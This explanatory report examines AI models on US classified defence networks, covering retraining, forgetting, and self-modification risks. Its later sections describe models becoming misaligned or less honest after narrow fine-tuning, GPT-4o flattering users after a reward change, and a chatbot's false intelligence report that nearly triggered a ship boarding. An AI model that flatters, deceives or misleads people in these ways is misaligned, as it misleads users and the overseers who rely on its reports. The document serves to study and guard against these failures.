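# AI models on classified defence networks: retraining, self-modification and access control

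## What AI runs on classified networks, and does it learn there?

The United States Department of Defense runs commercial AI models on classified networks, which carry state secrets. These are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which take in text, and often images, and produce text in reply. A model's replies depend mainly on its weights, a very long list of numbers that its maker sets by training it on enormous amounts of data. Engineers call a model frozen when its weights stay fixed after training, as they do in ordinary use. As far as public evidence shows, the language models on classified American networks are frozen.

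That may not last. In March 2026, news reports said the department was discussing a plan to train copies of commercial models on classified material, which would put secrets into the models' weights. No public report up to November 2026 shows that this training has begun, and none describes a model on a classified network that trained or altered itself. Most of what happens on these networks is secret, so the lack of a report is weaker evidence than it would be for a hospital. A frozen model is also only one part of the system an analyst uses, and the other parts can change from day to day.

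### The networks and their rules

A classified network is a government network that is approved to carry secret or top secret information and is separate from the public internet. The US military mainly uses SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network), which carries information up to the secret level, and JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System), which carries top secret intelligence. Everyday official work happens on NIPRNet, which holds unclassified but often sensitive material and connects to the internet through guarded gateways.

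A clearance is the government's finding that it can trust a person with secrets at a given level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person may still see only the secrets their job requires. Some secrets are also kept in compartments, such as the Pentagon's special access programs, which are open only to people the owner has admitted individually. When classified information reaches a system or person not cleared for it, officials call this a spillage.

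The department also grades the cloud data centres that host its software by Impact Level. Level 5 is the top grade for sensitive unclassified data, as Vincent (2026) explained in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Level 6 is for secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, wrote that both levels go no higher than secret. The first account is probably right. In September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, listed SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programs as destinations for the newest commercial models, as Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*.

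Before a system can run on any of these networks, a designated official must sign an authorisation to operate, which formally accepts the system's security risk. The authorisation covers only that system on that network, so permission for unclassified work does not by itself let the same product onto SIPRNet. ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it was allowed even for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

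### How a model gets there

When a member of the public uses ChatGPT, their question goes over the internet to computers that OpenAI controls. An analyst on SIPRNet cannot send questions that way, and the question may itself be secret, so the model has to be installed where the data is. No public account follows one installation from start to finish, so the sequence below combines what reporters have established with ordinary engineering practice.

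A model on a classified network starts as a copy of the supplier's commercial model. The supplier exports the weights as files, which run to hundreds of gigabytes for the largest openly published models, and someone moves them onto the classified network, typically on an inspected disk or through a transfer device that checks everything passing through it. The two versions have identical weights at first, but the supplier keeps improving the commercial one while the classified copy stays the same until someone brings in a replacement.

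The company that made the model often does not own the computers that run its files. Amazon Web Services and the data firm Palantir supply much of the secure hosting and software, according to The News' *Can AI protect classified data?*. A small market has also developed for making commercial models usable on secret data. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage, an AI platform that thousands of the department's teams use, told Fortune (2026) that this market was probably worth $2 billion. Officers therefore often use a model through at least one contractor besides its maker.

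*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close working partnership between AI companies and the Pentagon, based on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, released through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of machine learning, described the companies' engineers as "working in lockstep" with the department.

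The last step is serving the model to users. The best-described example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates for the Pentagon to organise intelligence. Analysts use Maven to call up satellite images and drone footage, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a syndicated BBC report. That data then went to Anthropic's Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology when preparing one-page briefs for their superiors.

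When an analyst asks a question, software of this kind generally puts the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of it. Often the software also searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones, a step called retrieval. The model takes in all of this text and computes a reply one fragment of a word at a time. The processors read the model's weights repeatedly during this process but never write to them, so the model keeps no trace of the exchange once the reply is finished.

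Retrieval is popular with security people because the documents stay in a store that can enforce need to know, so an analyst gets only what the job allows. Brian Raymond, who heads the data company Unstructured, made this case to The News. In the same article, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees a catch-22, since giving the tool too much data increases the security risk but giving it too little leaves it not very useful.

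The system around an AI model usually keeps a log, even if the model itself retains nothing. Users' questions, the model's answers and analysts' corrections are operational data, the records that real use produces, as are sensor feeds and reports. Some of this data can be more sensitive than anything that went into the system. In a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom, reported in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks which units are likely to have readiness trouble in the next 60 days. The reply is an assessment of military weakness that no single document contained. A model can therefore produce new secrets without learning anything, and a later training run could draw on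 the records that contain them.

### What can change while the weights stand still

The useful unit for thinking about all this is the deployed configuration: everything that determines an answer. In symbols,

answer = F( M(w, a; s, d, m, t, q) )

where M is the model's computation, w its weights, a any adapter, s the system prompt, d the retrieved documents, m whatever the system has saved from earlier sessions, t the results that tools return, q the user's question, and F the filters that screen the output. (Filters can screen the question on its way in, too.) Learning in the strict sense alters w or a. Everything else changes what the model receives or what happens to its reply afterwards.

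The table shows who can alter each part. The third column describes common commercial practice, but contracts for classified systems may divide these powers differently, and much of their text is still secret.

| Part | What it does | Who can usually change it | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds to any input | The supplier, by further training; the host, by installing another version; anyone who holds the files of an open model | Yes |
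| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights, trained separately, that staff can attach or remove | The supplier, or a contractor or government team with the equipment to train one | The original weights stay; the extra ones change |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before every request | The operator of the application, sometimes the supplier, and users who build their own assistants | No |
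| Filters | Block or rewrite requests and answers | Supplier, host or operator, depending on the contract | No, though a filter may be a small model with weights of its own |
| Retrieval store | Holds the documents that the system can fetch | Whoever adds, edits or deletes documents, including automatic feeds | No |
| Memory | Saves notes from earlier sessions and shows them to the model again | Users, and the system itself | No |
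| Tools | Let the model search, run code or query databases | The operator, the tools' makers, and in some set-ups the system itself | No |

An invented case shows how much room this leaves. An analyst asks in June which roads through a valley a truck convoy can use, and asks again in July. The weights are identical, bit for bit. Since June, though, patrols have filed forty new reports into the retrieval store, a contractor has replaced the mapping tool, and the operator has added a line to the system prompt that tells the model to disregard sources older than two weeks. The memory now also holds a remark by the analyst that he distrusts aerial photographs. The July answer will differ, perhaps for the better, perhaps because the new line threw out the one old survey that mentioned a weak bridge. Anyone who checked only the weights would report that nothing had changed. (Two identical questions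 a minute apart can also get different replies with no change at all, because most systems pick each word fragment partly at random.)

Most of the recorded defence examples are lighter changes of this kind. The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, answers from a curated collection of approved procedures, so its maintainers can change its advice by editing a document. A Pentagon task force works alongside military units to build AI agents, which are models that can act through tools, for example by running code or changing files, as well as answer questions. MeriTalk reported that one agent, built with the 101st Airborne Division, cut a piece of cyber work from 100 hours to 15. Harper cited a senior official's figure that the department's personnel had built 100,000 agents on its unclassified platform by April 2026. The builders wrote instructions, chose documents and connected tools,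 and few of them are likely to have changed a model's weights.

Other companies work on the data systems behind the models. In July the department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for core integration work on its War Data Platform, including data operations and tool integration, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The task force also builds tools on that platform. Even if a model's developer left its weights unchanged for a year, another contractor could change the model's inputs without considering the effect on the model.

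The memory and tools rows also matter because a system could bring about changes there on its own. Below, "self-modification" means any change to the deployed configuration made by the system's own action, whether or not anyone intended it. An agent that saves a misleading note to its own memory has modified itself in this sense, even if its weights haven't changed.

People also say that a model "learns" when it picks up a report format from two examples in a conversation. This lasts only while the examples remain in the text the model is processing. In a new session without them, the model no longer has the format unless a memory feature saved it.

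### Which models run there in late 2026

Anthropic was the first advanced AI company with tools in agencies that do classified work, and the government and the military had used its Claude models since 2024, according to the BBC report in MyJoyOnline. In July 2025 the department signed prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and the prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks, according to Biddle. In February 2026 xAI became the second company approved for classified settings, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI then announced its own agreement, which it said had more guardrails than any earlier classified deal.

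The large expansion came on 1 May 2026, when the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy their AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI, the maker of Grok) and Reflection, a startup that builds open models. Oracle joined a few hours later. The announcement included no prices or availability dates, and a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still settling the details. Martin quoted the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use".

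Emil Michael, the under secretary who serves as the Pentagon's technology chief, sorted the eight companies into open-source suppliers, makers of proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Unlike proprietary models, open models have weights that anyone can download, so the government can hold the weights itself and could retrain the models without the maker's help.

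Public evidence that these models are in use, and not just covered by agreements, is patchy. It is clearest for OpenAI and xAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters in September that people who work with Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. The May agreements permit the use of Google's and Reflection's models but contain little about daily use. Mazol used the future tense when he spoke later that month of spreading the newest models to secret and top secret networks.

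After a dispute over what the military could use Claude for, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months from 27 February to stop using the model. Anthropic later sued the government. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would move by the end of the month.

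On 5 October the department said that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and a spokesperson repeated the statement in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Several people familiar with the work told the BBC that Claude was still in use a week earlier, in intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's account, unless he was counting only some of the work that runs through the platform.

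On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He began with "Not for sort of war activities" and went on to rule out supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost and so a weak source. That answer does not exclude every use. In May Breaking Defense had mentioned reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. It is not publicly known whether any such use continues.

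Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that these models are "not just plug and play". Maven's users moved from one company's model to another's, which is about as large a change to the weights as a system can undergo, and the change didn't require any model to learn anything.

Most of the impressive numbers about military AI come from GenAI.mil, which is an unclassified service. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, all at Impact Level 5. About 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used it, and roughly half a million use it heavily, according to figures Mazol gave in September. Nobody has published comparable figures for language models on SIPRNet or JWICS. Vincent reports that the service's version of ChatGPT lets staff upload files and build custom assistants,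 so users can change several of the items in the table themselves. One official with access told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home.

Much less is public about other countries. The BBC reported that some American allies use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, but this does not establish what AI runs on their own classified networks. European law is unlikely to fill the gap, since the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, and its record-keeping requirements therefore do not cover military systems.

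### The plan to train on classified data

MIT Technology Review (2026) first reported the training plan, citing an unnamed US defence official. According to the article, models already answered questions in classified settings, including questions about targets in Iran, and the department was now considering letting them learn from classified material. The official expected this training to make models more accurate and effective at certain tasks. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* and Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* retell the same article more clearly but don't independently confirm it.

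Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained on classified data in a data centre accredited for classified projects. This would produce a separate military version and leave the public one unchanged. The department would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and only with a clearance. The department meant to test the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, and measure how well the resulting models performed. The Decoder described the plan as the first known sign that makers of language models might train on classified data. Earlier contracts had covered older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

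The official did not name a training method in these accounts. Since the plan concerns versions of existing models, the likely method is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. The training program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The update is w_new = w_old − η∇L, where L is the error, ∇L is the list of how strongly each weight affects it, and η is a small step size. After thousands or millions of these steps, the weights no longer match the original ones. A variant that needs less computation freezes the original weights and trains only an adapter.

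With retrieval, a report stays in a document store, where it has a classification marking, a list of people who may open it, and a way to delete it. Training spreads the report's contents across billions of weights, where they have none of these controls. Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that one model shared across the department could pass information to people without the clearance for it.

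Government ownership of the data also does not decide who controls the trained model, because its weights are made partly from a company's property and partly from state secrets. Reports also differ on who would run the training. The Decoder says the companies would, while Engadget says the Pentagon would.

Training a model, unlike running a frozen copy from the supplier, would require the department to keep a record of the model's lineage from the first run. Lineage means which data, code and earlier model produced a given set of weights. The department would also have to worry about data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to give the model a chosen fault.

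There is no public confirmation that any of this has started. Trials on unclassified images could have gone ahead without attracting much notice, and training on secret data would itself be secret. The trade publication DefenseScoop gave a weak hint in September, when it described the newest models on GenAI.mil as "military-tuned". But that service is unclassified, and tuning can mean anything from fine-tuning to a longer system prompt.

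The other hint comes from Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's share of the Pentagon's networks and also conducts attacks. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, told a conference on 12 October 2026 that the command was building a workforce of AI agents, including a full set to mirror one of its cyber protection teams. He said people check the agents' work every day, and "if there's retraining to be done, then the retraining occurs". He also spoke of watching the agents "learn and grow" before the command decides what they may do alone. For now, a human oversees all of their work. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) does not specify whether the agents work on classified systems or whether retraining changes any weights. If both are true, this would be the first public case of a language model that learns in service on a secret American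 network. But soldiers often use "retraining" for people, and Eubank may only have meant that somebody rewrites the agents' instructions after a mistake.

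## What happens when a model is retrained on operational data?

Armed forces retrain models because they often fight in places unlike those where they collected the training data. A detector trained only on images of tanks on sand may do badly with tanks in snow. Retraining on new operational data often fixes the immediate problem, but it can also make the model worse at tasks that nobody was testing.

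The documented military cases of retraining on operational data involve image-recognition models, and they show why the practice is attractive. Most of the evidence that retraining can do damage comes from civilian experiments on language models and from a mistake that OpenAI described in unusual detail.

### Accuracy falls when the scenery changes

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone video automatically, and the Maven Smart System grew out of it. Its original models are detectors, which mark the objects they recognise in an image. The first ones performed poorly, labelling clouds in Somalia as flying school buses and trees in Afghanistan as people, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book about the project. In another review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) noted that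 more than half of the early detections were wrong.

The detectors improved, but they performed worse when the military moved them to new places. Their success rate dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Manson told The Wire China that the detectors could not recognise objects in snow or distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for judging whether a strike had worked.

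The American team gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the detectors on them. The detectors' scores started to recover, though Manson gave no final figure. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she described the retraining as happening "overnight", while in another interview she stressed that the recovery took time. Both could be true, because a training run may finish in a night, but a single detector can need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

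Labelling has been a weak point from the start. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Some data was also erased before anyone could label it. When the team wanted to build a submarine detector, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after each mission.

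All of Maven's percentages are rough. The team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no figure for how well humans did the same job. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports a later comparison that put Maven at about 60% and analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps at 84%. A single success rate can also hide false alarms. Long after the military sent Maven to Ukraine, the system still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed.

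Smaller changes than a new continent can matter too. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, that they had noticed a detector getting worse as the weather shifted. It still worked, but they went to the developers, who improved it across different conditions. They could do this quickly because the corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, timed to match military exercises. (People often call this kind of decline "drift", as if models wore out with use. The decline actually comes from changes in what the cameras see.)

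Those soldiers noticed the problem themselves, but the software may not warn users. In 2021 an experimental Air Force target-recognition program did well under ideal conditions, then performed poorly after what *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* calls a subtle tweak. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, called the program "confidently wrong". According to Military Times, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence.

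### Faster retraining at sea

The Navy has gone furthest in making retraining routine. Its Project AMMO, which began in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, updates the detection models on underwater drones that hunt for mines. Alex Campbell, who handles Navy work at that office, said updates are needed because the seabed of the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii and adversaries keep changing their tactics. His remark was quoted by Latent AI, one of the project's suppliers.

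Before the project, an update could take six months, partly because sailors had to take a drone out of the ocean to load new software. The Navy can now send a new model to a drone when it surfaces. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy showed a 97% reduction in update time, to a few days, at an exercise in the autumn of 2023. According to gCaptain, Campbell said the AI tools let the Navy use ten fewer sailors on missions that had become two days shorter.

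The Navy has continued to fund this work. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported an award that extended it beyond mines. In 2026, the Navy signed a contract worth up to $99.7 million for technology intended for use in the mined waters of the Strait of Hormuz, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*.

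Domino, the lead software supplier, claims an even larger gain than the Navy demonstrated, reporting in *Mean time to effect* (2026) that retraining itself went from 12 months to 6 days. A six-day cycle is valuable if an enemy lays a new type of mine, but neither Domino's page nor the news reports give accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether the retrained detector still finds the old types. Domino also places the shared development work at Impact Level 5, so AMMO is not clearly an example of training on a classified network.

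### How a detector forgets

Each training step adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error on the current examples. If those examples all show desert, the error measures only performance on desert, so training can make a change that helps slightly there even if it does great harm in forest. Engineers call this loss of earlier ability catastrophic forgetting, though it is usually partial.

A hypothetical detector is right 90% of the time in both desert and forest. A unit deploys to a desert, collects several months of images, and has a contractor retrain the detector on them. Its accuracy rises to 96% in desert but falls to 70% in forest. The unit then checks the new version against its log of 10,000 recent images, of which 95% show desert.

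| | Desert (9,500 images) | Forest (500 images) | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90% right, 950 errors | 90% right, 50 errors | 90% right, 1,000 errors |
| After retraining | 96% right, 380 errors | 70% right, 150 errors | 94.7% right, 530 errors |

The average accuracy is 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 70 = 94.7%. The new version nearly halves the unit's overall errors, so the officer who approves it makes a sensible decision for the desert. But it triples errors in forest. If the unit moves to a forest, its detector will be right 70% of the time, even though its last reported accuracy was 94.7%.

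If p is the share of desert in the images, the new version has the higher average when 96p + 70(1 − p) is greater than 90, or when p is above about 77%. A log from a desert deployment will nearly always contain more desert than that. Splitting the results by terrain would show the drop in accuracy on forest images if the sample is big enough. A check on 400 images from the same log would include only about 20 of forest. The old version would typically get 18 of them right and the new one 14, and a gap of four images could easily be due to chance.

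The usual remedy is to mix older examples into the new training set, which engineers call rehearsal or replay. When the set includes forest images, a change that worsens performance in forest raises the measured error, so training tends to avoid it. The contractor must have kept those images, though, and must accept a slightly smaller gain in the desert if the two conflict.

Nobody has published figures that show whether Maven's detectors forgot anything in this way. Manson's interviews cover the recovery in Ukraine but not how the retrained versions then performed in a desert. Maven may have avoided much of the trouble by keeping many separate detectors. The team cut more than 1,500 of them down to about two dozen for Ukraine, and Probasco describes a system in which users select which algorithms to apply. Training one detector only for snow doesn't degrade a separate one trained for sand,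 but somebody must choose the right detector and notice when the snow melts and a different one is needed.

A language model is harder than a detector to protect from losing skills during retraining, because one set of weights does all its jobs. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* contrasts Maven's detectors, which suppliers often tune on narrow data for one task, with the language models added later, which were trained on web text, books, code and much else. If the department fine-tuned such a model on two years of reports from the Persian Gulf, the model could get worse at recognising Korean place names, doing arithmetic or flagging weak sources. Testers can look for a detector's losses by splitting its results by terrain, but they can't check a general model for every loss because no one has a complete list of what it can do.

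Rehearsal is also harder to arrange for a commercial model, because the supplier has the original training data and a classified copy normally arrives as weights alone. The department could not simply reuse that data, but it could write its own general examples or have the supplier add some.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Before a company releases a language model, it trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. This training changes the same weights as the rest of its training, so later fine-tuning can undo some of it, even when the new examples are unrelated to dangerous requests.

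In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning models such as Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on benign, commonly used datasets weakened their safety training, though less than deliberate attempts to remove it. Both models are now old, and a current one may lose more or less. But the mechanism isn't specific to a particular product. Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely contains refusals, so training on it does nothing to preserve them.

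Fine-tuning on harmless reports can weaken a model's refusals, including ones the military would want to keep. Some officers might welcome fewer refusals, because a commercial model that declines to discuss explosives is of limited use to a bomb-disposal unit, and the department has insisted on being able to use its models for any lawful purpose. But the same fine-tuning could also weaken a refusal to help an insider cover up a leak, or to write malicious code for a user with no legitimate need for it. A test of the model's skill at summarising reports would not reveal these unintended changes.

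Qi and colleagues concluded that a model may lose its safety training through custom fine-tuning, even if that training was impeccable. This matters for the Pentagon's plan to train copies of commercial models, because the supplier's safety results describe the model it shipped. They are weak evidence about a copy that the military has trained further, so someone would have to run the tests again on the new weights, inside the classified network.

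### Narrow training can have broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code gave harmful answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour on unrelated subjects.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises that experiment and much of the work that followed. Other researchers got the same effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, using the open model families Qwen (Alibaba), Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google). They also produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest possible, so even a small update file can cause a large change in behaviour. In a layer with a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about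 67 million numbers, a rank-1 adapter changes the whole grid using two lists of 8,192 numbers each, or 16,384 in total.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of test answers counted as misaligned rose from zero to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure to lie, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. For an intelligence analyst, the drop in honesty may matter more than lost refusals, since a refusal is visible and a dishonest answer may not be.

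The same researchers then tried to repair the damaged model with steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers but leaves its weights alone. They calculated a pattern of activity associated with honesty in the original model and added it to the damaged model's processing. In two variants, honesty rose to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above where it had started. Yet 24.2% and 20.8% of answers were still misaligned, and an inspector who relied on the honesty test would have passed the model anyway.

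Testers can also miss the damage by asking the wrong questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, so a model may answer some kinds of question badly and others well. They also varied the learning schedule (the size of the training steps and how it changes over time), looking for versions that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general. They found no strong examples, which suggests that a contractor can't avoid the problem just by adjusting the schedule.

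More encouragingly, they also found that the model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before any narrow training, helped predict how well it would answer each one afterwards. If that holds for larger models, testers could use a model's activity before retraining to decide what to test most thoroughly.

It is unclear how much of this applies to military data. These experiments used bad advice or bad code presented as good answers. Maintenance logs and patrol reports don't look like that, and none of the experiments shows that training on them would turn a model against its users. The closest military equivalents are probably in cyber and deception work. Army Cyber Command's records, for example, might contain a lot of code written to break into systems. It is an open question whether fine-tuning a model on that code would have the same effect as fine-tuning it on insecure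 code passed off as ordinary help, and it is important to test this before sharing such a model with other units.

Researchers do have ways to limit the spread. One is to penalise the new model for moving too far from the old one:

total error = error on new examples + λ × D(old answers, new answers)

D, usually the KL divergence, measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they give to each possible next word, and λ sets how much that difference counts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) used a penalty of this kind to find ways of fine-tuning that avoid broad misalignment. The method could suit a classified network because it requires the original model and some ordinary questions, but not the supplier's training data. But it won't protect behaviour that those questions don't cover, and a high λ limits how much the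 model can learn.

### When approval becomes the target

Retraining can also go wrong because the data rewards the wrong behaviour. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in detail how this happened in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI had trained the update partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and each has a weight in the total score. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward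 signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A user with a bad plan could get a frank answer, which scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, or a flattering one, which scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on approval. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The ranking flips when the main signal's weight drops below 62.5%, even though the answers and what each signal measures stay the same.

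OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it before release had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. Late on Sunday the 27th it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

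This is one company's account of its own mistake, and the company calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The account is still useful evidence about mixing training signals. The main signal had limited the flattery until other signals diluted it. Safety examples in a fine-tuning set could be diluted in the same way. A few hundred may be enough at first but too few once another hundred thousand operational records are added.

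Maven's interface lets people validate the labels that its detectors produce, according to CSIS. One officer told Manson that his own part in approving them was a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." It is not publicly known whether these approvals are used in retraining. If they are, the results could be misleading. For example, if a detector marks 100 vehicles, of which 80 are real, and a hurried officer accepts 98, at least 18 mistakes would enter the next training set with human approval. The detector would then be learning largely from its own output. Grading it against the accepted labels would also give a score of 98%, although only 80% of its detections were correct.

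A language model could become biased towards the views of particular commanders. Analysts might correct a draft's spelling and format but leave its conclusion alone when it matches what their commander already thinks. A model trained on those corrections would get better at writing assessments that pass without comment, which are not always accurate.

Outcomes would be a better training signal than approval where the military can get them. The Maven Smart System can store battle damage assessments, and a later photograph might show that a supposed rocket launcher was a water tank. But these records cover only the places someone chose to strike or revisit, so they contain little information about targets the detector missed.

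OpenAI also had an advantage in catching its mistake. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company could see within two days that something was wrong. The Maven Smart System has perhaps 80,000 users, based on CSIS's extrapolation from older figures. Those users can't post screenshots of a strange answer online, and many might mistake a flattering assessment for a good one.

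## What happens when a model learns from its own output?

When an officer accepts a detector's labels without checking them, the detector's mistakes go into its next training set. A language model's mistakes can also reach its training data, but through more steps. An analyst asks the model a question and pastes the answer into a report. The report goes into an archive, where other analysts read and cite it. A year or two later, a contractor collects the archive to train a new version of the model, and the old answer becomes an example of what a good report contains. Engineers build some AI systems to update themselves, but a model without that ability can still be trained on its own output through people's ordinary work, without anyone deciding that it should be.

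The archives on classified networks probably already contain some AI-generated text, since officials have used AI models to help prepare briefs. If the Pentagon goes ahead with its plan to train models on classified material, the training data could include those briefs.

*Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on machine-written language in society, distinguishes two loops. In the technical loop, developers train a model directly on model output. In the social loop, machine-written text lasts only if people or institutions keep it, and what they keep can later become training data. The social loop can have consequences without any retraining, as in the best-known military example.

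### How an error enters the archive

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

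An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells CNN's account. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation.

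The story relies on four anonymous sources. One of them called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying (Ynetnews, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*). It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A defence official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

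The analyst's second use of AI caused much of the harm because it put the claim into the standard report format, which commanders are used to trusting. In a chat window, a strange claim still looks like a chatbot's answer. Once such a report is in the archive, a person collecting training data would have no easy way to tell it from other reports unless somebody had labelled the text as machine-written.

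Officials caught this error because they were about to board a ship based on it. A wrong claim about a road surface or a unit's fuel supply would rarely get the same attention. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, and that different parts of the government have no common standard for verifying what AI tools produce. Some of those errors may still be in the archives.

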